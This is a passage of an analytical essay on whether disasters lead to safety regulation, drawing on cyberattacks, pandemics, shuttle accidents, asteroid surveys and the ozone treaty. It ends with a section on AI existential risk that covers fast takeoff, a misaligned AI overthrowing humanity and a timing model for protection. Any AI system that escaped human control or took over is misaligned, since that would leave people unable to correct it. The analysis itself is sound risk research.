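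The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had issued only voluntary guidelines. In December 2018 the GAO reported that TSA's pipeline security staff had at one point shrunk to one person, and that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had told the agency they had no critical facilities. A more direct warning came in February 2020, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that ransomware had shut down a natural gas facility for about two days. The operator's emergency plan did not cover cyberattacks.

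TSA issued its first mandatory directive on 27 May 2021, 20 days after the attack. Owners of critical pipelines had to report incidents within 12 hours, keep a security coordinator on call, and compare their defences with the voluntary guidelines within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific protections. Companies complained that it was too rigid, and TSA rewrote it a year later to give them more choice over how to meet its aims.

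The agency could move this fast because the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Congress had passed after 11 September, already allowed it to issue urgent security directives without public consultation. But these directives expire unless TSA renews them, and the agency didn't propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the cyberattack.

### Why petrol queues mattered more than blackouts in Ukraine

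On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In December 2016, they used malware that could operate a substation's switches by itself, and about a fifth of Kyiv lost power for an hour. American officials investigated and issued alerts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened an inquiry into whether grid control centres should be disconnected from the internet. None of this placed new duties on American pipelines or water utilities.

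Colonial's attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but millions of Americans saw the resulting queues at their local filling stations. Those queues probably explain why TSA used a power it had held for almost twenty years. Because TSA already had that power, the first rule took weeks instead of years. The attacks on Ukraine's grid had less effect on American rules, partly because the American grid already had binding security standards. Distance may also have mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, since California changed its laws after an earthquake in Mexico City.

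### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released malware, later called NotPetya, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself and made data on infected computers unrecoverable. Within hours it had disrupted the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, a FedEx subsidiary and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. White House officials estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion, equal to the highest estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States.

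Companies had some warning. Microsoft had published a fix in March for a weakness that NotPetya exploited, and in May the WannaCry malware had used the same weakness to disrupt British hospitals. But NotPetya could also steal passwords from one computer and use them to enter others that were up to date, so the fix alone would not have been enough.

The White House blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Sanctions followed in March, and prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020. Congress created CISA in November 2018 but gave it little power over private companies. The attack led to no binding federal security rule for the industries that had suffered most. Insurers made a more lasting change. Merck's insurers spent years in court arguing that their policies excluded acts of war, and in 2023 the Lloyd's of London market began requiring its members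 to exclude some state-backed attacks. A company that loses its cover has a stronger reason to improve its defences, but the exclusion itself only shifts the cost of the next attack from the insurer to the company.

### Why cyberattacks focus attention poorly

Most of these attacks fail at least one of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. SolarWinds' customers had been installing the affected updates for about nine months before anyone announced the problem. Nothing stopped working, and the victims were spread across many organisations, most of which had lost information the public would never see. Companies and officials also usually learn of an intrusion before the public does, which gives them more time to prepare an explanation.

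The origin of an attack is also often disputed. The American government took four months to formally blame Russia for the SolarWinds hack. Until officials name a culprit, people can reasonably disagree about whether they are dealing with crime, spying or war, and each calls for a different remedy.

Cybercrime is also not rare. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, mostly from fraud. That is more than NotPetya cost the whole world, but the public learned of it as a yearly total. Like road deaths, the losses are spread across many people, who may come to treat them as a normal cost of using computers.

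A hidden attack can still change policy where officials don't need the public's support. Biden could issue his 2021 cybersecurity order without Congress, and much of it concerned the government's own computers. Imposing costs on private companies usually takes stronger and longer-lasting pressure.

### Rules that arrived late or disappeared

In autumn 2024 newspapers reported that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft called Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone networks. Officials eventually counted at least nine affected companies. The hackers collected large numbers of call records, listened to some political figures' calls, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had warned in June 2022 that Chinese state hackers were entering telecom companies through known flaws in network equipment.

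On 15 January 2025, days before a new president took office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. It also proposed that they certify a security plan every year. In November 2025, a new majority voted two to one to cancel the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to steps that carriers had voluntarily agreed to take. The legal objection was serious, because Congress had written the law to govern wiretaps, not network security in general. But the FCC did not replace the ruling with another binding rule. By then, the Department of Homeland Security had also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden's order had created to investigate major incidents. The board was studying Salt Typhoon at the time.

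The rule on reporting attacks has been delayed. In March 2022, ten months after the Colonial attack and weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires companies to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA has issued a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. Businesses objected that it was too broad and duplicated other rules. The objection had some merit, since the federal government already had 45 separate reporting requirements. CISA missed its deadline of October 2025 and postponed the final rule to May 2026. Until companies have to report, hidden attacks will remain harder to count, which is one reason attacks get little attention.

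| Attack | Measure | Time to legal step | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | No binding federal security rule | – | – |
| SolarWinds, disclosed December 2020 | Security statements from software suppliers | 5 months | Collection began after 3½ years; requirement dropped in January 2026 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Incident reporting by pipeline owners | 20 days | In force within 3 weeks |
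| Colonial Pipeline and others | Incident reporting across critical industries | 10 months | Not in force within 5 years of the Colonial attack |
| Salt Typhoon, reported autumn 2024 | Duty on carriers to secure networks | About 4 months | In force at once; cancelled after 10 months |

### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency called it a "coordinated cyberattack" (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water.

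The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Many of these devices were directly reachable from the internet. The hackers changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

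The harm to most people was slight. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* reports that in Braham, a town of about 1,700, a pump stopped and the city asked residents to save water, but workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Minnesota's IT agency said its count included any system with confirmed malicious activity, and Fortune (2026) notes that this activity didn't always interrupt service. Michigan officials said that all nine affected systems there had kept operating safely, according to Casey (2026), *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*.

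Statements like these are accurate, but they can lead readers to make the mistake that Dillon and colleagues found after near misses. Braham's backup tank and manual controls did show resilience, but we can't infer from them what would have happened if the hackers had tried to do more than lock operators out. At least one victim found that someone had altered the programs running on its controllers.

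Iran is the main suspect. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) described one official document linking the attacks to Iran, and the United States was at war with Iran at the time. But no American agency had formally blamed Iran by 13 August, according to GZERO Media (2026).

AI's role in the water attacks is easy to overstate. In August, five federal agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, and that this greatly reduced the skill and time an attack required. They thought the hackers were mostly exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. Axios linked these scripts to the device at the centre of the water attacks, but the scripts were for Siemens controllers, and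 the FBI had seen the July tampering only on Rockwell Automation controllers. Neither the July alert nor the August advisory attributes the Minnesota attack to AI. Changing the password on an exposed device doesn't require AI, though AI could help less skilled hackers attack more kinds of equipment.

### Earlier warnings about water

Federal agencies had described this danger almost exactly. They published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it on 22 July, four days before the attack. The EPA (2026) also said in April that some water systems had already been disrupted. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists earlier incidents in New York in 2013, Pennsylvania in 2023 and California in June 2026.

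The rules for water systems had large gaps. Since 2002 federal law has required systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, but the systems themselves certify that they have done so. About four fifths of the country's 49,500 community systems are smaller than that and are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). The EPA said in 2024 that over 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the basic requirements. Its inspector general examined 1,062 large systems and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, serving 26.6 million people.

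In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the security of control equipment during their regular inspections of water systems. Republican-led states and industry groups sued. Volz (2026) reports in *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* that they argued the agency had no authority to require the checks and that small utilities couldn't afford them. The EPA withdrew the requirement that October. Just over a month later, a town in western Pennsylvania disclosed that hackers tied to Iran had briefly taken over equipment that adjusted its water pressure.

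States carry out these inspections every three years, so most systems would have had at least one security check by July 2026 if the requirement had survived. Finding a controller that anyone can reach over the internet isn't especially difficult, so the checks might have prevented some of the Minnesota attacks. Inspectors would have needed the right skills, which critics doubted they had, and utilities would have needed the money to act on the findings. TSA and the EPA tried to make security advice mandatory within two years of each other, TSA for pipelines and the EPA for water systems. Unlike the EPA, TSA had clear legal authority and a recent crisis, a fuel shortage, to respond to.

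### What followed the water attacks

Two weeks after the attack, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set the kind of security standards for water utilities that Republicans and the industry had long opposed, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover both drinking water and wastewater. A broader water bill takes a softer approach, with grants and training. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* lists one of that bill's programmes at $25 million a year from 2027 to 2030, or about $500 a year for each community water system if divided equally.

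Several water associations support another option, an independent body that would write binding standards under the EPA's supervision, much as NERC does under FERC. The industry is less hostile to regulation than it was in 2023. But the Congressional Research Service points out that an attack on a water system, unlike one on the power grid, normally harms only the community it serves. Water utilities therefore have less reason to want binding rules for one another than power companies had before 2003.

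Public attention had already begun to fade by 24 August, when Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) described the attacks as disappearing into the media's "rear-view mirror". But Illinois lawmakers were still negotiating the details of their own legislation in late September, according to Shea's *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities* (2026).

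## Disasters without protection and protection without disasters

If the 2026 attacks on water systems lead to no binding rules, histories of safety regulation will probably leave them out. The Exxon Valdez spill, 11 September and the 2003 blackout are well known partly because laws followed them, so we can't use such cases alone to estimate how often disasters lead to protection. Researchers would also have to count the disasters that changed nothing and the protections people adopted without a disaster.

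| | Protection followed | Little protection followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster at home** | Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez; cockpit doors after 11 September; binding grid standards after 2003 | Texas freeze of 2011; NotPetya |
| **No disaster at home** | American ban on most ozone-depleting spray cans, 1978; asteroid surveys; preparations for avian flu | Defences against suicide hijackers before 2001 |

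The bottom-right cell of the table is the hardest to fill because people usually notice a missing defence only when a disaster strikes, and the danger then belongs in the top row.

An invented example shows why all four groups matter. Suppose researchers follow 1,100 towns for ten years. Floods strike 100 of them, and 20 of those build new defences. Of the 1,000 towns that stay dry, 50 build new defences. Flooded towns are therefore four times as likely as dry ones to build defences (20 per cent against 5 per cent). Yet 80 per cent of the flooded towns do nothing, and 50 of the 70 towns with new defences never had a flood. Someone who studied only the 20 towns that flooded and then built defences couldn't work out any of these figures.

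Disasters can therefore make protection more likely even when most disasters don't lead to protection and most protection doesn't follow a disaster, as in this example.

### Natural disasters and national policy

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had reported to the United Nations under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 set of goals for reducing disaster risk. Officials scored their own country's progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The researchers measured policy change as the change in a country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015.

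They compared this with the number of natural disasters in each country in 2007–2011, and with the deaths and economic losses those disasters caused and the number of people they affected. A flood that shocks one country may be ordinary in another, so they divided each figure by the country's average over the previous 10, 20, 30 or 40 years.

About three quarters of the countries reported progress, though the average gain was only about 0.2 points. Countries that had suffered more disasters than usual, or worse ones, did not improve more. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and adjusting for income, type of hazard and starting score made little difference. As a partial exception, scores for preparedness and for the priority governments gave to reducing risk rose more where economic losses had been unusually high, but this result depended on the past period used for comparison.

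Individual countries varied a great deal. Japan and Chile both had economic losses several times their 30-year averages, and Japan's included those from the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain of all, but Japan's did not change.

Japan's result also shows that a general score can miss major protection against one particular danger, since the country set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012 and imposed stricter rules on reactors in 2013. The scores are also self-reported. A disaster may reveal weaknesses that officials hadn't noticed, and an honest official might then give a lower score even while the government was fixing them. Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and don't measure whether people became safer. The disaster records also include events that killed as few as ten people, whereas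 Birkland's theory concerns rare shocks.

The study is good evidence that governments don't routinely make broad improvements to their policies after a few bad years. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single great disaster.

### Patents after disasters

Inventors seem to respond to disasters more consistently than governments do. In *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, Miao and Popp (2013) counted patents for earthquake-resistant buildings, earthquake detection, flood control and drought-resistant crops in up to 30 countries over about 25 years. They compared each country with itself at other times and adjusted for worldwide trends.

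Patents for all four technologies rose after the matching kind of disaster. An extra 1,000 earthquake deaths led to roughly 19 to 24 per cent more patents for earthquake-resistant buildings over about five years. An extra $1 billion of flood damage led to 5 to 11 per cent more flood-control patents in the same year. Foreign disasters had smaller effects, and patents for earthquake-resistant buildings did not rise after earthquakes abroad. Miao and Popp concluded that people learn from disasters but adapt reactively, and that private companies are unlikely to develop much protection against climate damage before it happens.

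These results don't necessarily contradict those of Nohrstedt and colleagues, because an inventor who expects customers after an earthquake can start work without waiting for a legislature. But Miao and Popp counted patents and did not test whether the new technologies saved lives.

Personal experience of a disaster can also lead inventors to work on its cause instead of defences against it. Keding and Ritterrath (2025), in *Inventors’ Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, found that French and German inventors who had been through natural disasters later produced 8.2 per cent more green patents, mainly for technologies that cut emissions.

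### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was harmful and rare, but it was not sudden in Birkland's sense. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and American health agencies began responding in the first week of January. Most Americans heard little about the virus until February or March.

The pandemic took over the political agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues compared it with other outbreaks since 1995 and estimated that every additional 1.7 million cases worldwide brought almost 70 per cent more entries about new diseases in the Congressional Record. Stories in the New York Times rose by more than 300 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because the data covered only nine months of the pandemic, but the other outbreaks had much smaller effects on the newspaper's coverage.

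Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion economic package. The laws funded testing, treatment, unemployment benefits and business loans, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform the public health system after the emergency ended.

Some reform followed. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office to coordinate pandemic preparedness. According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, the office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed one official to lead the office. The White House said several of its policy councils were sharing the work.

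Money is also short. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that American agencies asked in July 2026 for $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for health emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat. *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*, from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, shows that the president instead proposed cutting the budget of BARDA, which develops emergency vaccines and drugs, from $1.05 billion to $654 million, and ending the programme that helps hospitals prepare. Agencies have an interest in asking for more, but the gap between the two proposals is very large.

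International reform has been slow. In December 2021, countries set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and they finished the main text in April 2025, according to IISD, a research institute. A committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved it that May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). But countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines that result, and 60 of them must then ratify it. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for the annex. Even if countries meet it, the agreement won't open for signature until more than seven years after the pandemic began, whereas binding grid standards were being enforced less than four years after the 2003 blackout.

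In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, with the United States voting against it (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). The declaration isn't binding. In a July draft (United Nations, 2026), governments described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert body that WHO and the World Bank founded in 2018, concluded in May 2026 that the world was "not safer from pandemics" (*The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, 2026). The board thought that new programmes had helped, but that political division, environmental disruption, more travel and falling aid had offset the gains. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poorer countries affected, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board's judgement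 about overall safety combines many uncertain trends, but the slower vaccine deliveries are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments had learned from COVID-19.

COVID-19 therefore belongs partly in each column of the table's top row. It led to enormous relief efforts, faster vaccine development and some new institutions, but several of the protections that needed continued funding or cooperation have weakened or stalled.

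### Organisations that learn and forget

Organisations can also forget a lesson after acting on it. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch, killing seven astronauts. Seals in its booster rockets had failed, and NASA had come to accept damage to such seals because earlier flights had survived it. The agency grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the booster joints.

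In February 2003 Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Investigators found that foam had broken off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which they had pictures, and that managers were again treating a known fault as acceptable. They also found that NASA's safety staff still lacked the independence that the Challenger investigators had recommended.

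NASA had fixed the seals, which is instrumental learning, but it had not kept the broader lesson that a run of lucky flights isn't evidence of safety. Engineers can build a better joint into every rocket, but managers, including those who join years after the accident, have to keep applying a lesson about judgement.

Studies of whole industries suggest that organisations learn from serious failures, but that the lessons do not always last. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported in 2010 that organisations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. But Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found in 2015 that drug companies tended to swing between safety and other goals, concentrating on safety after a serious error and later drifting away from it. Flood insurance purchases similarly fall off as time passes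 after a flood.

### Asteroid surveys and the comet that hit Jupiter

No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous ones. The work began with warnings. In 1980 researchers proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, and in 1992 a NASA group recommended a network of telescopes to find most asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The network would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but nobody funded it in full.

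In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year earlier, so people around the world were watching when the impacts left dark marks, some larger than Earth. That same week, a committee of the US House of Representatives called on NASA to plan a survey that would find, within ten years, the large asteroids and comets that cross Earth's path. In 1998 NASA formally adopted a similar goal, to find 90 per cent of the large asteroids within a decade, and reached it a few years late.

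The comet harmed nobody, but it fit much of Birkland's description of a focusing event. It revealed a possible future harm, and millions of people saw it at about the same time. Advocates already had a detailed and fairly cheap proposal from 1992. That proposal was itself partly a response to an event, because Congress had asked for the study after an asteroid several hundred metres wide passed within about 700,000 kilometres of Earth in 1989. Unlike the near misses in the hurricane experiments, this one encouraged protection, perhaps because nobody could credit the outcome to good defences.

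Other events besides the comet collision also influenced the 1998 decision. That March, astronomers announced that an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, but soon withdrew the warning, and Hollywood was about to release two films about impacts. NASA set its goal four years after the collision, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

Later progress depended less clearly on events. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then. Its yearly budget for this work rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The budget then doubled to $40 million in 2014. The explosion probably helped, but the budget had already grown about fivefold before it. In 2022 NASA tested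 a defence that nobody had yet needed by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid, which changed the asteroid's orbit.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured such damage.

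This is the clearest case here of protection without a disaster, since the main evidence was a theory backed by laboratory work. It was also fairly easy. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but manufacturers could switch to other gases or pumps, and some already had because customers were worried. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and the government left most other uses alone.

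An international treaty took longer. In March 1985 countries agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. This "ozone hole" was far worse than anyone had predicted. In September 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

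The ozone hole may not have been the focusing event. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that it had little influence on the talks. Scientists hadn't yet established its cause, and the negotiators worked mainly from predictions about the ozone layer as a whole. American officials also had estimates that the benefits of preventing skin cancer would far exceed the cost of controls, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had accepted the need for international limits in 1986.

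Benedick knew the negotiations well, but he was also defending a treaty he had helped to write. Satellite pictures of the hole made the danger easier to grasp, and they may have affected public opinion even if no one cited them in the negotiations. The hole's influence is clearer after 1987. By March 1988 scientists had linked it to CFCs, and DuPont promised to stop making them. In 1990 countries agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. A credible warning may have been enough for the first limits. The full ban followed evidence of real damage, though there had still been no disaster that killed people in one place.

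### When governments act early

*Anticipatory Policymaking*, Rob DeLeo's 2015 book, examines how governments deal with emerging problems, including pandemic influenza, before the worst harm occurs. DeLeo and his colleagues later argued that the best opportunity for prevention comes when an indicator worsens gradually over a long period, because officials then have a reason to act and time to do it. When cases rise quickly, as in 2020, the emergency takes up time that officials might have spent on prevention. Attention tends to fade if an outbreak ends quickly, as SARS did in 2003.

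Avian influenza is the main example. The virus began spreading in South-East Asia in 2003 and never infected more than about 120 people a year. DeLeo and colleagues estimate that only eight more human cases led to roughly a third more entries in the Congressional Record, but had no clear effect on New York Times coverage. Legislators were apparently responding to specialists more than to a frightened public.

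In 2005 and 2006 Congress provided about $6 billion for influenza preparations, protected vaccine makers from some lawsuits and passed the law that created BARDA. Recent events helped even here, because SARS had shown how fast a new disease could travel and Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the government over its lack of preparation.

The investment was useful when a different virus arrived. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026), which supports more research funding, credits BARDA with advancing at least 127 COVID-19 products. But the government had used up much of its stock of protective masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020. Parts of the preparedness law, which Congress had passed before the COVID-19 pandemic, lapsed in 2023, and members of Congress were still trying to renew it in February 2026.

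DeLeo and colleagues add that early action usually prepares for a danger without removing its causes. Preparations for avian influenza concentrated on vaccines and emergency management rather than on the poultry farming and trade that help such viruses spread. The ozone treaty did restrict the source of the harm, but it affected only a few producers, who could expect to sell the substitutes. In all these cases, experts could measure or calculate the danger and had a specific proposal that cost little compared with the possible loss. Those conditions help but don't guarantee action, since stronger cockpit doors met most of them before 2001.

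### How far the pattern holds

The evidence best supports the claim that a disaster can make protection more likely. Patents and flood insurance purchases both rise after disasters, and histories of American law contain many convincing examples. However, the evidence does not support the claim that disasters usually lead to protection, and national policy scores give some evidence against that claim.

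Nobody knows whether most protection follows disasters, because nobody has counted the routine improvements that engineers, regulators and companies make without a disaster. A visible event has usually helped bring about large or costly measures, but it may happen in another country or on another planet, and it doesn't have to kill anyone. The spray-can ban of 1978 shows that a theoretical warning can be enough, at least when a cheap substitute is available.

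## When a society can learn from disaster and when it cannot

The blackouts, the shuttle accidents and the attacks of 11 September left behind investigators, engineers and legislators who could work out what had gone wrong and change it. Some people who write about AI fear a disaster that would leave nobody able to do this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies usually put adequate protection in place only after a focusing event.
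2. A fast takeoff may bring no focusing event that is both survivable and early enough to act on.
3. By default, therefore, protection will be missing when a decisive event becomes possible.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called harm endurable if people can recover from it and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. He called a risk existential if the harm would be terminal for humanity as a whole. People learned to deal with dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee such dangers and pay for protection in advance.

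One of his examples is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. The scientists couldn't test this safely, so they had to rely on calculation.

Terminal harm can also be local, as when a genocide destroys a people. Outsiders can still learn from it, much as California learned from an earthquake in Mexico City, but global terminal harm would leave no outsiders to learn from it.

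Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AI in an essay for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Alignment, in his sense, means getting a powerful AI system to pursue goals that people can live with. He argued that developers have to succeed at alignment on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. He also thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, as they have had in other sciences.

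The argument's conclusion is a little stronger than its premises. If protection *usually* follows a disaster and a fast takeoff *may* not bring a suitable one, it follows only that protection could easily be missing. Its absence also matters only if there is something to protect against. According to a Lawfare review of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The history of disasters can help answer only the last.

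### Whether protection has to wait

The argument depends only on the claim that expensive protection is much less likely without a disaster. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for the stronger claim that protection usually comes only after a disaster. The stronger claim is unproven, and the American ban on most CFC spray cans, which did not follow a disaster, is a clear exception to it.

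AI seems to be one of the harder cases. Unlike the makers of CFCs, an AI company that slows down to work on safety has no substitute product to sell, and may lose its lead to a competitor. Bostrom adds that reducing an existential risk is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. He also points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

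But officials sometimes act on an indicator that worsens over a long period, as they did with avian influenza. One indicator for AI is how fast models improve. The AI company Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company would reach if its models improved twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. An indicator that changes this quickly gives officials less time to act than a slowly spreading virus does.

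### What a useful disaster requires

People can learn from a disaster in time only if they survive it, it comes early enough, they trace it to its cause, it resembles the later danger, and they have a remedy ready.

A society can learn from a disaster only if people survive it and still control their own defences. Steve Fuller, a critic of Bostrom, argued in an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, that a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. Even if he is right, survivors who had permanently lost control to an AI system might understand exactly what had gone wrong and be unable to do anything about it.

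The explosion of TWA Flight 800 came early enough to prompt useful protection before the 11 September attacks, but people drew the wrong lesson because many of them blamed a bomb. The 2011 Texas freeze met every requirement except the last, because nobody had a binding winter standard ready.

The cause of an AI disaster could be harder to identify than a frozen pipe. If a criminal used an AI system to attack a hospital, officials might reasonably treat the attack as a crime and strengthen the hospital's passwords. That response would do little to stop a later system that acted without a criminal's instructions.

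The probabilities of meeting these requirements also multiply. Suppose that after a survivable disaster there is a two in three chance that people trace the cause, the same chance that the disaster resembles the later danger, and the same chance that a remedy is ready. If these are independent, all three hold only about 30 per cent of the time. This estimate leaves out politics, and many disasters with a known cause and an obvious remedy still lead to no new protection.

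### What a record of survival is worth

If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be around to record it, so the fact that people have survived every technology so far is weaker evidence than it might seem that they will survive the next one.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out how misleading the historical record could be, mainly for natural dangers such as asteroids and enormous volcanic eruptions. In its simplest example, a vast eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on about 50 of them. That leaves about 550 planets with anyone to study the past, and only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, have an eruption on record. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the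 worse the underestimate, and the paper concludes that history gives no basis for confidence about events certain to kill everyone.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out an important piece of evidence, the observers' own survival. Suppose they don't know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 per cent or 5 per cent. Their chance of lasting ten periods is about 0.25 per cent at the higher rate and 63 per cent at the lower one, so having lasted that long is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that over a long record this effect cancels out the bias, so the frequency people observe is close to the true one.

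Thomas's reply seems right for a danger that stays the same over a long record, such as asteroids. AI's record is short, and the danger is changing. Suppose capable AI systems had been in use for four years, and that the yearly chance of a decisive event was either 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of four years without such an event would be 66 per cent in the first case and 96 per cent in the second. After four such years, someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the 10 per cent rate a 41 per cent chance of being correct. Even this fall from 50 to 41 per cent exaggerates what the record shows, because the early systems were probably too weak to cause a decisive event whatever their goals, so surviving them is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

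Survivorship bias also affects the history of safety laws, since historians can study reforms only in societies that lived through their disasters. They can learn from these cases how quickly people responded to a survivable disaster, but not how often a survivable disaster comes before a decisive event, because no global decisive event has ever happened.

### A simple model of the timing

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much timing matters. Let T be the number of years between the first AI able to cause a survivable disaster and the first able to cause a decisive one, and let R be the response time in years. Survivable AI disasters happen at an average rate of λ a year, and a fraction q of them prompt the right response.

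If disasters happen independently and at a steady rate, those that prompt the right response happen λq times a year on average. Only those in the first T − R years help, because protection prompted by a later one wouldn't be in place in time. The chance that at least one useful disaster happens early enough is

1 − exp(−λq(T − R))

where exp(−λq(T − R)) is the chance that none does. If R is longer than T, the chance of timely protection is zero. The table takes q to be 0.3.

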